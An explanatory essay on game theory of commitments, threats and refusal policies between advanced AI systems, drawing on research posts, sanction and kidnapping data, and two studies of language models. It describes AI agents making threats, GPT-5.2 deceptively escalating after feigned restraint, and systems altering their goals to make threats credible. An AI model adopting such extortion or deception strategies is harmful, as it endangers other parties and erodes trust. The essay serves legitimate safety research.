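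Such an agent seems to have no need to join a commitment race. It can take its time and then do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this might prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that never thought of an obvious compromise. Even that depends on two large assumptions, that the agent can work out afterwards what it would have chosen and that others will believe it will act accordingly.

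But updateless agents can still make incompatible demands. Suppose A thinks that a fraction f of its possible opponents would read its policy and adapt to it, while the rest would insist regardless. With the payoffs from the game of Chicken, a policy of yielding to anyone who insists would bring A only 10 units every time, because the adaptable opponents would take advantage of it. A policy of always insisting would bring 90 from each adaptable opponent and nothing from the rest, so it is better whenever f is above one in nine. If B starts with similar beliefs, it will choose the same policy, and both will insist and get nothing.

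In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto (2024) treats this as a general trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns about others can avoid some fights, but others may exploit that dependence. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a comment that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, since it can learn anything and still react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self still has to decide which information should affect the agent's actions. No rule for deciding this works for every set of beliefs, so agents with different starting beliefs may choose policies that clash.

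Another reader suggested a compromise in which agents are updateless about what they observe but always act on the results of their own calculations. No agent would then have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto worried that other agents might not give up the advantages of doing otherwise, especially if they had made commitments early.

Soto also questions the assumption that superintelligent agents would be clever enough to avoid such clashes. As a Go program improves, it finds humans easier to beat, but not copies of itself, and bargaining may be more like playing against a copy. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to trick each other out of a little more. Soto concedes that the ability to coordinate could grow faster than the ability to trick, but that would be an extra assumption, since it doesn't follow from high intelligence alone.

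### Preparing for a clash

Agents that can't be sure of making compatible demands could at least decide beforehand what to do if their demands clash. Clifton suggests layers of conditional commitments, in which incompatible demands lead to a second bargaining process, and failure there leads to a third. A related safeguard is a safe Pareto improvement, which changes how delegated agents bargain without leaving any principal worse off.

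Making a clash less harmful can make agents more willing to risk one. Suppose a second round of bargaining would give A and B 30 units each if both insisted, instead of nothing. A now does better by insisting whatever B does, getting 90 instead of 50 if B yields and 30 instead of 10 if B insists. The same is true for B, so both insist and get 30 each, when they would have got 50 each by yielding. This is still far better than a catastrophe. The new game is also a Prisoner's Dilemma, so agents might be able to solve it by reading each other's code. But an agent that had expected its opponent to yield in the original game might do better by refusing the second round.

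In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposes a procedure that never rewards a larger demand. Suppose an agent thinks that 12 units each is fair, but the other side honestly believes that the fair split is 11 for the agent and 13 for itself. Accepting that split would reward the other side for its skewed view. The agent can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, because the other side then gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing to the even split.

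Each agent prepares a list of such concessions, starting with what it considers fair. A's list might begin with 100 for each side, followed by 98 for A and 99 for B, then 96 and 98. Suppose B thinks 90 for A and 110 for B is fair, and also gives up two units for every one the other side loses. The lists meet at 80 for A and 90 for B. If B had started from a more extreme split of 80 and 120, they would have met at 60 and 80. So B gets 100 if it shares A's idea of fairness, 90 if it is somewhat greedier, and 80 if it is greedier still. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes and generalizes the idea.

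The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful version, in which each side receives what the other considers its fair share. In the first case, A would get 90 and B would get 100. But an agent's demand would then have no effect on its own payoff, whereas greed lowers that payoff in Yudkowsky's version. The agent could therefore raise its demand to hurt the other side, or threaten to, without losing anything itself.

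DiGiovanni agrees that two agents who adopt Yudkowsky's procedure will avoid conflict without rewarding larger demands, but he objects that one of them may refuse to adopt it. He imagines an AI system called Friendly, which shares human values, and another called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that, without the procedure, Friendly will back down, and it would lose little from conflict anyway. It also expects Friendly to make a more aggressive demand once the procedure has removed the danger of a disastrous fight. In the game of Chicken, if Clippy thought Friendly would yield with probability 0.9, it would expect 81 units from insisting, so it would turn down a procedure that it expected to give it 60.

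Friendly could promise to demand no more if Clippy took part than if Clippy didn't. But Clippy would find this hard to verify, because it would have to know how Friendly would have behaved in a situation that never arose. Clippy's decision to take part might also change what Friendly believes about Clippy. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident that Friendly will yield, but notes that this needs a separate argument.

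### How often would demands clash?

This refutes the claim that sufficiently capable agents must reach agreement, but it doesn't show how often they would fail to. That depends on what agents believe about one another, how well they can bind themselves, and how much a fight would harm them. Kokotajlo says he doesn't consider disastrous commitments the default outcome.

More reliable commitments could make clashes more frequent. Suppose both sides in a game of Chicken try to commit to not yielding, and a side yields if its attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds half the time, they collide 25% of the time. If each succeeds three quarters of the time, they collide 56% of the time, and each side still benefits from trying. One side would do better not to try only if the success rate were above 80%.

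The number of bargainers and the rules for reaching agreement also matter. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal below a certain threshold. A wasteful equilibrium always exists if agreement must be unanimous, whereas every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule. The majority-rule result is reassuring if several AI systems can settle a dispute without the most stubborn one, but less so if that system is strong enough to wreck whatever the others agree on, since it then has a veto in practice.

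People seem to exploit commitments less than theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) ran an experiment based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. When only responders could commit in advance to rejecting low offers, they had the same incentives as proposers in the ordinary game, but their demands were less aggressive than proposers' offers. An AI system that learned to bargain from human examples might pick up some of this restraint, though training it to maximise its own winnings could remove it.

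## Are threats that work ever carried out?

An agent that has committed itself to an aggressive demand does harm only if the other side refuses. If Bob pays, Alice has her $1,000 and no reason to spend $500 on destroying his savings. If she can tell beforehand that he won't pay, she has no reason to threaten him. Baumann makes this argument in a footnote to *Research priorities for preventing threats*. Agents that predict each other perfectly would therefore make only threats that succeed, and would never have to carry them out. If real systems predicted each other almost this well, they would very rarely carry out threats, however often they made them.

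### The threat as a three-step game

Alice first chooses whether to threaten Bob. If she does, he pays or refuses, and if he refuses, she presses the button or backs down. If each knows the other's payoffs and sees every move, we can solve the game by working backward from the last move. As before, Alice would back down after a refusal, so Bob would refuse and she gains nothing by threatening him.

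If she has wired the button so that a refusal sets it off, Bob pays because refusing would destroy his money, and his payment keeps the button from going off. The button destroys nothing in either version. Game theorists call the moves that players actually make the path of play, and the destruction of Bob's money is off that path.

Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reach the same result for the unwired button: a threatener who would lose by carrying out the threat gets no money. They also consider a threatener who would benefit from doing the harm, as a rival might if it hated the target or had a use for painful simulations. If the game lasts a fixed number of rounds, the victim pays nothing and this threatener does the harm. Paying in the last round would give the victim no protection, so the victim doesn't pay, and the same reasoning then applies to each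 earlier round. If the game has no fixed end, the victim can make a stream of payments, and the threatener refrains from the harm to keep receiving them. This helps the sceptic, since AI systems might expect to deal with each other for a very long time.

### When the threatener can't tell who will refuse

Suppose Alice has wired the button but doesn't know what Bob will do. Let q now be the probability that he refuses to pay. As before, her threat is worthwhile on average if q is below two thirds. If q is 0.6, she makes an average of $100 per threat and destroys her target's savings three times out of five.

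In general, if a successful threat brings the threatener G and an executed one costs it C, threatening pays as long as G × (1 − q) is greater than C × q, which is true whenever q is below G / (G + C). With a demand of $1,000, the threshold depends on the cost of pressing the button:

| Cost of pressing | Threatening pays if the refusal rate is below |
| --- | --- |
| $50 | 95% |
| $500 | 67% |
| $1,000 | 50% |
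| $5,000 | 17% |

These numbers are only illustrative, and the threshold is an upper limit, not an estimate of how often targets would refuse. But a practice of making threats can clearly be profitable even if the threatener often has to carry them out.

Better prediction can greatly reduce the number of threats that are carried out. Suppose Alice has a hundred potential targets, each with $10,000, of whom 60 would pay and 40 would refuse. If she can't tell them apart, she threatens all of them, makes $40,000 after costs and ruins 40 people. If she has a test that classifies each person correctly 90% of the time, she threatens only the 58 people who test as payers and ruins the four among them who refuse. With a test that is 99% accurate, she would ruin fewer than one person on average.

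However, this improvement depends on the button being expensive to press. If pressing it costs only $50, the 90% test saves nobody. The 42 people who test as refusers include six who would actually pay, and their $6,000 is more than the $1,800 it would cost to carry out the threat against the other 36. So Alice threatens everyone and still ruins 40 people. She would leave the apparent refusers alone only if her test were considerably better. The fewer resources it takes to create suffering, the more accurate a threatener's predictions have to be before carried-out threats become rare.

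A threatener may also choose a demand that some targets will refuse, even when a smaller one would always succeed. Suppose half of Alice's targets would pay up to $1,000 and half up to $3,000, she can't tell which are which, and carrying out the threat costs her $500. A demand for $1,000 always succeeds, while a demand for $3,000 succeeds half the time and brings in an average of $1,250 after costs. She therefore demands $3,000 and carries out the threat against the half who refuse. This is the earlier problem of private information, but here failed bargaining leads to an executed threat.

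Perhaps superintelligent agents could read a target's code to find out whether it would give in. A commenter on Baumann's argument pointed out that a threatener might refuse to read it. The threatener could commit to making the threat whatever the target had decided, and this commitment would be credible because a policy it had never read couldn't deter it. The target could commit to refusing in the same way.

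Even if AI systems can read each other's code perfectly, that doesn't settle which should give way. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann finds two outcomes equally plausible. The threatener may commit first and the target give in, or the target may refuse and the threatener back down. As in the game of Chicken, harm occurs only if neither side gives way.

### Carrying out a threat after a refusal

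The simplest explanation for a threat being carried out is a binding commitment, which leaves the threatener no choice. Without one, the threatener needs another reason to act at a loss to itself, and the most familiar is reputation. Suppose 20 more potential targets will hear what Alice did to Bob. Pressing the button costs her $500 now, so it is worthwhile if it raises each target's chance of paying her $1,000 by more than 2.5 percentage points.

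The economist Ernesto Dal Bó and his co-authors describe a corrupt judge who gives defendants harsher sentences than they deserve if they don't bribe her. Her severity towards one defendant influences the next. Their model builds on work by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, who showed in 1982 how a long-lived player can profit from seeming tough if its opponents are slightly unsure what kind of player it is. This incentive weakens as fewer opponents remain. If two AI systems controlled nearly everything and expected to meet no one else, neither would have much reason to carry out a threat to impress others.

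Konrad and Skaperdas (1998), in *Extortion*, modelled gangs that demand money from shops and found that gangs can destroy property in equilibrium, even when none of them makes a mistake. Gangs that think about the future often waste fewer resources than short-sighted ones, but not always. Police protection also has mixed effects, since gangs may respond by increasing their activity.

Carrying out a threat can also impress people who are not potential targets. Baumann mentions Mafia members who gain authority this way and children who gain status by bullying. But he expects the signal to hurt the threatener more often than it helps, because others learn that the threatener is a dangerous partner.

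Making a threat can cost the threatener future trade. Suppose that by threatening Bob, Alice loses the $300 she could have made from future business with him, whether or not he pays. With the original $500 button, threats then stop being worthwhile at a refusal rate of 47%, down from 67%.

Retaliation can make threats less profitable. Baumann imagines that Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000. If he is certain to use it when she uses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500. Leaving aside the lost trade, threatening then pays only if the refusal rate is below 29%, and the threat ratio falls from 20 to 4.4. But Bob has to convince Alice that he would still pay for revenge after his money was gone. Baumann thinks people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, and that criminal prosecution may be one of the main reasons extortion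 is fairly rare. Superintelligent rivals might have no court to prosecute extortion, but they could punish each other directly. If Alice has already irrevocably committed to her threat, Bob's retaliation can't deter her and only adds to the destruction.

### Several threateners and several targets

A target may face more than one threatener. Suppose Bob has $10,000, and ten people each have a button that can destroy all of it. Each demands $1,000. Paying protects Bob only if he pays all ten, which would leave him with nothing, so he has no reason to pay anyone.

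Baumann uses the term "threat auction" for a contest in which threateners outbid each other with ever larger threats. He worries about such auctions because a target that can't satisfy everyone is likely to see some of the threats carried out. But he tentatively thinks the auctions would not work very well. The more threats a target receives, the more it would have to give up to satisfy them all, and the more attractive it becomes to refuse everyone. Threateners who foresee this should stay out of the auction.

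Threateners can stay away only if they learn about each other in time. If ten of them each wired a button without knowing about the others, all ten would be refused. Bob can lose his money only once, but the harm from ten threats to create suffering minds would add up.

A single threat can also have several targets, especially if it concerns suffering, which many agents may want to prevent. In another of Baumann's variations, Alice's button takes $1,000 from each of ten people. Each would like the others to pay her off, and each risks paying for nothing if the others don't. Baumann thinks this might make extortion less attractive, but he isn't confident that dividing the target would be a reliable defence. If Alice had already committed to pressing the button unless she was paid, she could end up pressing it because the ten disagreed about who should pay.

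### How often do people carry out threats?

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) lists 1,412 cases, drawn from news archives and other records, in which governments threatened or imposed sanctions. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 cases (60%) and only threatened them in the other 567. Some governments imposed sanctions without threatening them first, so the 60% is not the share of threats that were carried out.

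The data on success are more damaging to the sceptic's argument. Counting negotiated settlements as successes, the sanctions succeeded in 576 cases. The target came to terms at the threat stage in 262 of these cases and only after sanctions had begun in 314. Even allowing for sanctions imposed without warning, this suggests that a threat can work after the threatener has started to carry it out.

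The damage from sanctions builds up over time and the sender can stop it, so carrying out the threat increases the pressure on the target. Alice, by contrast, has nothing left to bargain with once she has pressed the button. An AI system that created suffering minds gradually, and offered to stop if its rival gave in, would be in the same position as a government imposing sanctions. The argument that successful threats cause no harm applies best to harm that happens all at once.

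Refusals are common even when the threat is military. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) identified 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change the status quo or face force. The target complied fully in 87 cases, or 41%. This figure doesn't show how often the other threats led to an attack. Some threateners were bluffing, and others may have wanted a refusal. In July 1914, Austria's leaders hoped that Serbia would reject their ultimatum and give them a justification for war.

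Threats backed by troop movements or other shows of force succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the rest. Greater military strength did not help, since threateners that outspent their targets militarily succeeded in 36% of cases and those that spent less succeeded in 60%. Sechser has argued that giving in to a powerful state does more harm to the target's reputation, which gives the target more reason to hold out. Strong states may also make bolder demands.

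Kidnappers seem to kill a fairly small share of their victims. In Colombia, captors killed about 5% of victims, according to an analysis titled *The Crime Triangle of Kidnapping for Ransom Incidents in Colombia, South America*, as cited by Guerette, Pires and Shariati (2018) in *Detecting the Determinants and Trajectories of Homicide Among Ransom Kidnappings*. *Held Hostage*, a study by Loertscher and Milton for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, recorded 1,483 Westerners kidnapped by militants, pirates and other groups. The captors executed 110 of them, or 7.4%, according to Security Praxis' *Kidnapped by terrorists*.

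These rates cover all victims, including those whose families or governments paid. If 90% of families paid, and kidnappers killed only when a family refused, a 5% death rate would mean that half of all refusals ended in a killing. If 50% paid, it would mean one in ten. Kidnappers also kill for reasons other than enforcing a threat. Guerette and colleagues report that professional negotiators consider inexperienced kidnappers the most likely to kill, and they cite a study that found many killings to be hostile and spontaneous. An experienced gang has more reason to keep its victims alive, because kidnapping is a business. *Crime science and crime epidemics in developing countries* (Stubbert, Pires and Guerette, 2015) notes that most researchers see kidnapping as a calculated crime, in which offenders expect a quick ransom and little risk of arrest.

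### What the records leave out

Threateners choose whom to threaten, and records miss many of the threats that work quietly. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes in which one side could threaten the other. In 600, the target gives in to a threat so quickly that nobody else hears of it. In 300, the target is so certain to refuse that the other side never makes a threat. In the remaining 100, a threatened target might or might not give in, and 40 of the threats are carried out. A researcher who found only those 100 disputes would report that 40% of threats are carried out. The true rate is about 6% of the 700 threats made, or 4% of all disputes.

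Sechser warns that older collections of international crises may have missed some of the most successful threats because the target complied before a crisis developed. Morgan and colleagues face the same difficulty with standing threats, such as the sanctions that the United States, in a sense, permanently threatens against every country for offences like sponsoring terrorism. They left most of these threats out because including them would have vastly overstated how well threats work. Kidnapping records are probably biased too, since a family that pays quietly may never tell the police, while a murder is harder to hide.

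So we can't derive a probability for AI systems from the human data, but the data do show that threateners who calculate their interests sometimes have to carry out their threats. AI systems might do so more or less often than people. Better prediction would reduce the number of threats that are refused, but more reliable commitments would make it harder to back down after a refusal. Threats might also be carried out less often but cause more harm overall, if the few that were carried out were vastly larger.

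### Threats between AI models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) provides a little direct evidence about present-day AI. In 21 simulated crises, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match it. They did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude usually did so at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it more often went further than it had said it would.

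The models' nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes. Payne found that the few successes came from players that had already shown they would follow through. That pattern gives a threatener a reason to carry out threats for the sake of its reputation. The game offered eight concessions, from a small one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one.

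The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Two of the three escalations to all-out nuclear war resulted from these accidents. A threat can be carried out by accident even if the target was about to give in, and perfect knowledge of the other side's intentions would not prevent this.

The models were playing leaders in a crisis and lost nothing real by fighting, so the setting may explain much of their refusal to concede. They were also far less capable than the systems in the argument for astronomical suffering. Still, each could study its opponent's record and usually predicted the opponent's next move fairly well. GPT-5.2's opponents concluded from its restraint that they could safely ignore its nuclear signals. In several games with a deadline, it then surprised them by escalating sharply near the end.

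## Would a policy of refusing threats stop them from being made?

Alice has no reason to threaten Bob if she knows that he will refuse, so his refusal never harms him. A refusal policy is a known rule of rejecting threats, either always or with a set probability. Its best-known advocate is Yudkowsky, who thinks that agents benefit from being able to respond to offers of trade but not from being able to respond to threats.

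### Doing at least as well as a rock

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a rational agent should normally do at least as well for itself as a rock, since it could always behave like one. His example adds a third option, Nuke, to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and if either player chooses it, both get −100.

Using the earlier payoffs, suppose A threatens to choose Nuke unless B cooperates, and plans to defect if B cooperates. If B gives in, A gets 5 and B gets 0. If B were replaced by a rock with "defect" written on it, A would have no reason to threaten it, so both would defect and the rock would get 1. B does worse than the rock because it can understand the threat and react to it.

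*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, considers a victim who has already received a threat. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it became public. She has a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts people perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay. The victim then gets a letter saying that the program is running.

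Paying at that point saves the victim $999,000. But the blackmailer can foresee that people who reason this way will pay, so she targets them. An agent that follows functional decision theory considers how the outcome, including the blackmailer's prediction, would change if its decision procedure gave a different answer. If the answer is "pay", she sends the letter and the agent loses $1,000. If the answer is "refuse", a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends it. The agent therefore refuses, even if it has already received the letter. Functional decision theory is one of the logical decision theories, which also include updateless ones.

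Real threateners make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A policy of refusing then costs $1,000,000 × e on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000, so refusing is better if e is below 0.1% and paying is better if it is above.

For Bob, who would lose $10,000 if he refused and $1,000 if he paid, the same calculation gives a limit of 10%. If threateners would always target someone who gives in, the highest tolerable error rate is the loss from meeting the demand divided by the loss from the threatened harm. This is a problem for the sceptic, because the argument for astronomical suffering concerns threats of enormous harm. If a target considers the threatened suffering a million times worse than meeting the demand, refusing is the better policy only if fewer than one threatener in a million would threaten it anyway. That count includes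 both threateners who misjudged the target and those who never tried to predict it.

A logical decision theory does not always recommend refusing threats. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* explains that an agent following such a theory acts according to which opponents it expects to meet. For example, it would normally defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, but it would cooperate with the rock if it thought that 90% of its opponents were agents that cooperate only with those who cooperate with the rock. These agents are also not especially kind to each other. One that wanted paperclips would cooperate when that led to more paperclips, and would presumably make threats for the same reason.

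### Giving in some of the time

A target that always refuses may suffer great harm because of a threatener's mistake. Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) describes a less harmful policy from Yudkowsky's fiction. The target gives in often enough to avoid most of the damage, but not often enough for the threatener to gain from making the threat.

In an ultimatum game over $10, a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. A responder that considers $5 each fair can accept an offer of x dollars with probability p. The proposer then gets (10 − x) × p on average, which is less than $5 whenever p is below 5 / (10 − x). That limit is 5/6 for an offer of $4 and 5/9 for an offer of $1.

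| Offer | Proposer keeps | Accept with probability just under | Responder's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | $5 | 100% (always accept) | $5.00 |
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

A responder that rejected every unfair offer would get nothing in the last four rows. Either way, the proposer does best by offering $5.

One reader suggested accepting an offer with a probability equal to the share offered, so 40% for $4 and 10% for $1. This also makes an even split the most profitable proposal, but it wastes more money when the proposer is stubborn or has a different idea of fairness.

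Samin applies the same reasoning to a game of Chicken in which the winner gets 5, the player who yields loses 1, and each player loses 100 if they collide. The players could toss a coin to decide who yields, which would give each an average of 2, so he treats 2 as the fair share. If the other player has committed to not yielding, and the agent yields with probability p, the other player expects 5p − 100(1 − p). This is below 2 if p is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. By yielding 97% of the time, the agent holds the other player to an average of 1.85, so the other player would have done better by agreeing to toss the coin.

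If the other player ignores the policy, the agent still collides 3% of the time. Its average payoff is then about −4, compared with −1 if it always yielded and −100 if it never yielded. The agent loses little by deterring exploitation in this game, but a 3% chance of astronomical suffering would be extremely bad.

The chance of refusal can be this low only because a collision is so bad for the other player. If the other player would lose 10,000, a refusal rate of about 0.03% would be enough. This is encouraging for conflicts that would devastate both sides. But Alice loses only $500 by pressing her button, so Bob must refuse just over two thirds of the time to make her threat unprofitable, and 95% of the time if she would lose only $50. The less a threatener loses by creating suffering, the closer this policy comes to always refusing.

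Haggling creates another problem. Suppose a proposer offers $1, which the responder accepts half the time, and offers an even split if the responder says no. The proposer gets an average of $7 and the responder $3. One suggested remedy is for the responder to turn down the opening offer, explain its policy, and say that a random rejection will be final. But a proposer may have a good reason to raise its offer, such as learning that the goods are worth more than it thought. A responder that never reopens negotiations loses some good deals, while one that does can be fooled by a proposer that only pretends to have such a reason.

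The policy also requires the agent to know the other side's payoffs. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about them to refuse. Another reader worried that the policy could be almost as wasteful as never giving in when the stakes are complicated and both sides stick to different ideas of fairness.

### Why a threatener might ignore the policy

A refusal policy deters only threateners that take it into account. James Faville, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, pointed out in a comment on Samin's post that the target and the threatener face much the same choice. If Bob can ignore Alice's commitment so that she doesn't exploit him, Alice can ignore his refusal so that she doesn't lose the chance of $1,000.

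The table shows what each ends up with, Alice first.

| | Bob refuses whatever Alice does | Bob pays if Alice can't back down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice threatens whatever Bob's policy is | $9,500 and $0 | $11,000 and $9,000 |
| Alice threatens only if she expects Bob to pay | $10,000 and $10,000 | Depends on who commits first |

The bottom left and top right are the two equilibria described earlier. Both sides risk ending up in the top left, each expecting the other to adapt. Samin's policy has the same weakness, since it makes this outcome less frequent without giving Alice a stronger reason to adapt.

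Bob could instead refuse Alice only if she had predicted his response before threatening him, and pay otherwise. This would avoid clashes with threateners that hadn't predicted his response, but it would encourage others not to predict it either. A commenter similarly argued that a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, so an agent that wants drivers to swerve has a reason to make itself as unresponsive as a boulder. Companies sometimes do this by assigning complaints to staff who have no authority to offer refunds.

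In reply, a defender of refusal distinguished natural boulders from those that somebody created to make others swerve. An agent following a logical decision theory would swerve to avoid a natural boulder but not one created for that purpose, even if the creator had never thought about that particular agent. The agent can use this distinction to decide when to refuse, but if the creator wrongly expected everyone to swerve, the boulder will still be on the road and the agent will hit it.

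A threatener might also attack an agent that refuses threats because doing so could influence other agents. Yudkowsky allowed for one exception to his argument about the rock, an opponent willing to accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* suggests a motive for such an opponent. It could choose Nuke against the occasional rock to deter its other victims from turning themselves into rocks.

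With the payoffs above, a threatener that chooses Nuke against a rock gets −100 instead of 1. When a victim gives in, the threatener gets 5 instead of 1. Punishing a rock therefore benefits the threatener if it keeps at least 26 victims giving in who would otherwise have stopped. The threatener can gain overall by punishing every agent that refuses if refusal is rare, but not if many agents refuse.

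### What could favour a world without threats

Faville accepts that something, such as cooperation between targets, might break the symmetry in their favour, but he thinks other factors could favour threateners. He is not convinced that the reasons for optimism are strong enough to make work on preventing threats unimportant.

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests that potential targets could promise to support one another, and notes that threats would be pointless in a population of agents that never gave in and were quick to punish extortion. How much support a target could expect would depend on whether the other agents objected to extortion itself or only to particular threats. A system that cared about suffering might have few allies who shared that concern, but rivals indifferent to suffering might still help it if they wanted to discourage extortion in general.

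They would have a reason to do so because threats destroy value overall. If Bob pays, Alice gains exactly what he loses, but if she presses the button, they lose $10,500 between them. Suppose two agents are equally likely to be the threatener or the target, and one threat in ten ends in destruction. Each threat then costs each agent $525 on average, so both would do better if neither could make threats. Baumann adds that an updateless agent might refuse to extort anyone for this reason, even once it was in a position to profit, if it thought its choice was closely enough linked to the choices of others.

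This reasoning fails for an agent that is confident it will make threats but never face them. That could easily be the case when the threats are to cause suffering, because such threats don't work on a system that doesn't care about suffering. Others could still threaten its territory or computing power, so it might have some interest in a general ban on threats, but probably less than its potential victims.

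Even agents that all want a ban may leave the work to others. Suppose extortionists take $1,000 a year from one of ten systems, chosen at random, so that each loses $100 a year on average. Each system could contribute $50 a year to a common defence, and each contribution lowers the chance of extortion by ten percentage points. If all ten contribute, extortion stops and each is $50 a year better off. But each $50 contribution saves the system that makes it only $10, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

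The coalition would also have to make its warnings effective. If it tells extortionists that it will punish them even if doing so harms the coalition, that is formally a threat too, and an extortionist that strictly refuses to give in to threats would ignore it. In the discussion of Samin's post, one participant argued that punishment meant only to deter would not work on sufficiently smart agents. Imprisoning criminals or refusing to trade with them could still make sense, because these measures directly prevent further harm. A coalition that cut off extortionists because they were dangerous partners would avoid this problem, if it had something they wanted to buy. Another commenter objected that a state can benefit from punishing people to discourage others, so even smart citizens should take its warnings seriously.

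When one side is better at predicting the other, the worse predictor may have the advantage. If Alice can read Bob perfectly and he can't read her, he can commit to refusing her threats and be sure that she will see it, while she can't influence him with a commitment that he can't see. The same advantage would help Bob if he were the one making threats, so differences in predictive ability could favour either the target or the threatener.

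Uncertainty gives threateners another advantage. Bob should refuse only if he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that Alice will carry out her threat, but Alice can profit from threatening him even if there is a 60% chance that he will refuse. If neither knows what the other will do, Bob has much more reason to back down than Alice does. A higher threat ratio can increase this imbalance. A target's best defence is therefore to make its policy known before anyone commits to a threat, as in a commitment race.

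### When is a demand a threat?

An agent that refused every demand backed by unpleasant consequences would do badly. One commenter gave the example of ignoring a bank that says it will repossess your house unless you pay the mortgage. You would lose the house, because the bank would rather have it than an unpaid loan and is only announcing what it would do in its own interest.

Eviction is similar. A landlord who loses $300 by evicting a tenant, but can then let the flat for $1,000 a month, has a good reason to evict whether or not the warning persuades anyone to pay. If nobody else wanted the flat, the landlord would just lose $300. Eviction would then make sense only as a way to influence this tenant or others, and the warning would be a threat. The tenant receives the same letter in both cases and may not know whether anyone else wants the flat.

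A target that refuses only threats gives threateners a reason to disguise them. Suppose bandits demand half of a farmer's wheat and say they will otherwise kill him and take all of it. If they would rather raid him than leave him alone, the demand is arguably an offer that leaves him better off than he would be without it. If a raid would hurt them more than the wheat would benefit them, the demand is a threat. Both kinds of bandits would claim to want a raid, so the farmer has to estimate how strong they are and how much they would mind a fight. Refusing only threats therefore doesn't avoid the problem of private information.

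An AI system might go further and alter its own goals so that it truly wanted to carry out the harm. The defender of refusal who distinguished natural boulders from deliberate ones would also treat this as a threat, because the system changed itself to influence others. But the target would have to know the system's history as well as its present goals. It might reward the threat because it believed the system had always had those goals, or make the opposite mistake and turn down an offer that could have prevented a disaster.

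### Do refusal policies deter kidnappers?

The United States has a public policy of never giving in to terrorists' ransom demands. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains that announcing such a policy can make a refusal more believable, because a government that has promised not to pay would lose credibility by paying.

Researchers disagree about whether refusing concessions deters kidnappers. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. Brian Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, found little evidence that the American policy protects Americans.

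Both could be right, because ransoms may encourage kidnapping in general while one government's refusal does little to protect its own citizens. Kidnappers may seize whichever foreigners they can find and learn their nationality later, or they may want publicity more than money. Families and employers may also pay when a government won't. The benefits of refusal are then spread among all potential victims, while most of the harm falls on the hostages whose governments refuse.

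The harm from refusing may be great. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the think tank New America, reported that jihadist groups had freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union, where several governments reportedly paid, but only 25% of their American hostages. Some of these groups might have treated Americans worse anyway, so ransom policy may not explain the whole difference.

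This evidence suggests that a policy of refusing threats can be public and sincere without deterring them very well. But it doesn't test refusal under the conditions its advocates have in mind, where every potential threatener can predict the target's response.

### Refusal by language models

Present-day AI agents can also be stubborn without deterring their opponents. The models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises never conceded anything, yet they kept threatening each other. They weren't following a strict refusal policy, though, since they sometimes de-escalated.

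To make a language model follow a refusal policy, a developer would need precise control over how it responds to threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of control in 101 scenarios where a model had to give in to a threat or refuse. Each scenario had two versions. In one, the threatener would harm the model's user, and in the other it would do something harmless that cost the threatener just as much, such as burning money. The researchers wanted the model to give in equally often in both.

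Simply instructing the model to do this worked much less well than training it on suitable examples or splitting the task into separate steps. The researchers had expected that a model might be less willing to give in if it knew the threat could not really hurt its user. They also suspected that explaining the underlying idea in the prompt could make a model answer more like a game theory text. If so, a threatener might be able to change a model's response by rewording a threat.

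The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is far less capable than current models, and the study did not test whether a refusal policy deters threats. But a developer who wanted Bob's agent to refuse just over two thirds of the time would have a similar problem matching a specific rate. A rule of always refusing would probably be easier to implement. Oesterheld and colleagues think it is harder to make an agent respond equally to the two kinds of threat than to make it less willing to give in to one of them.

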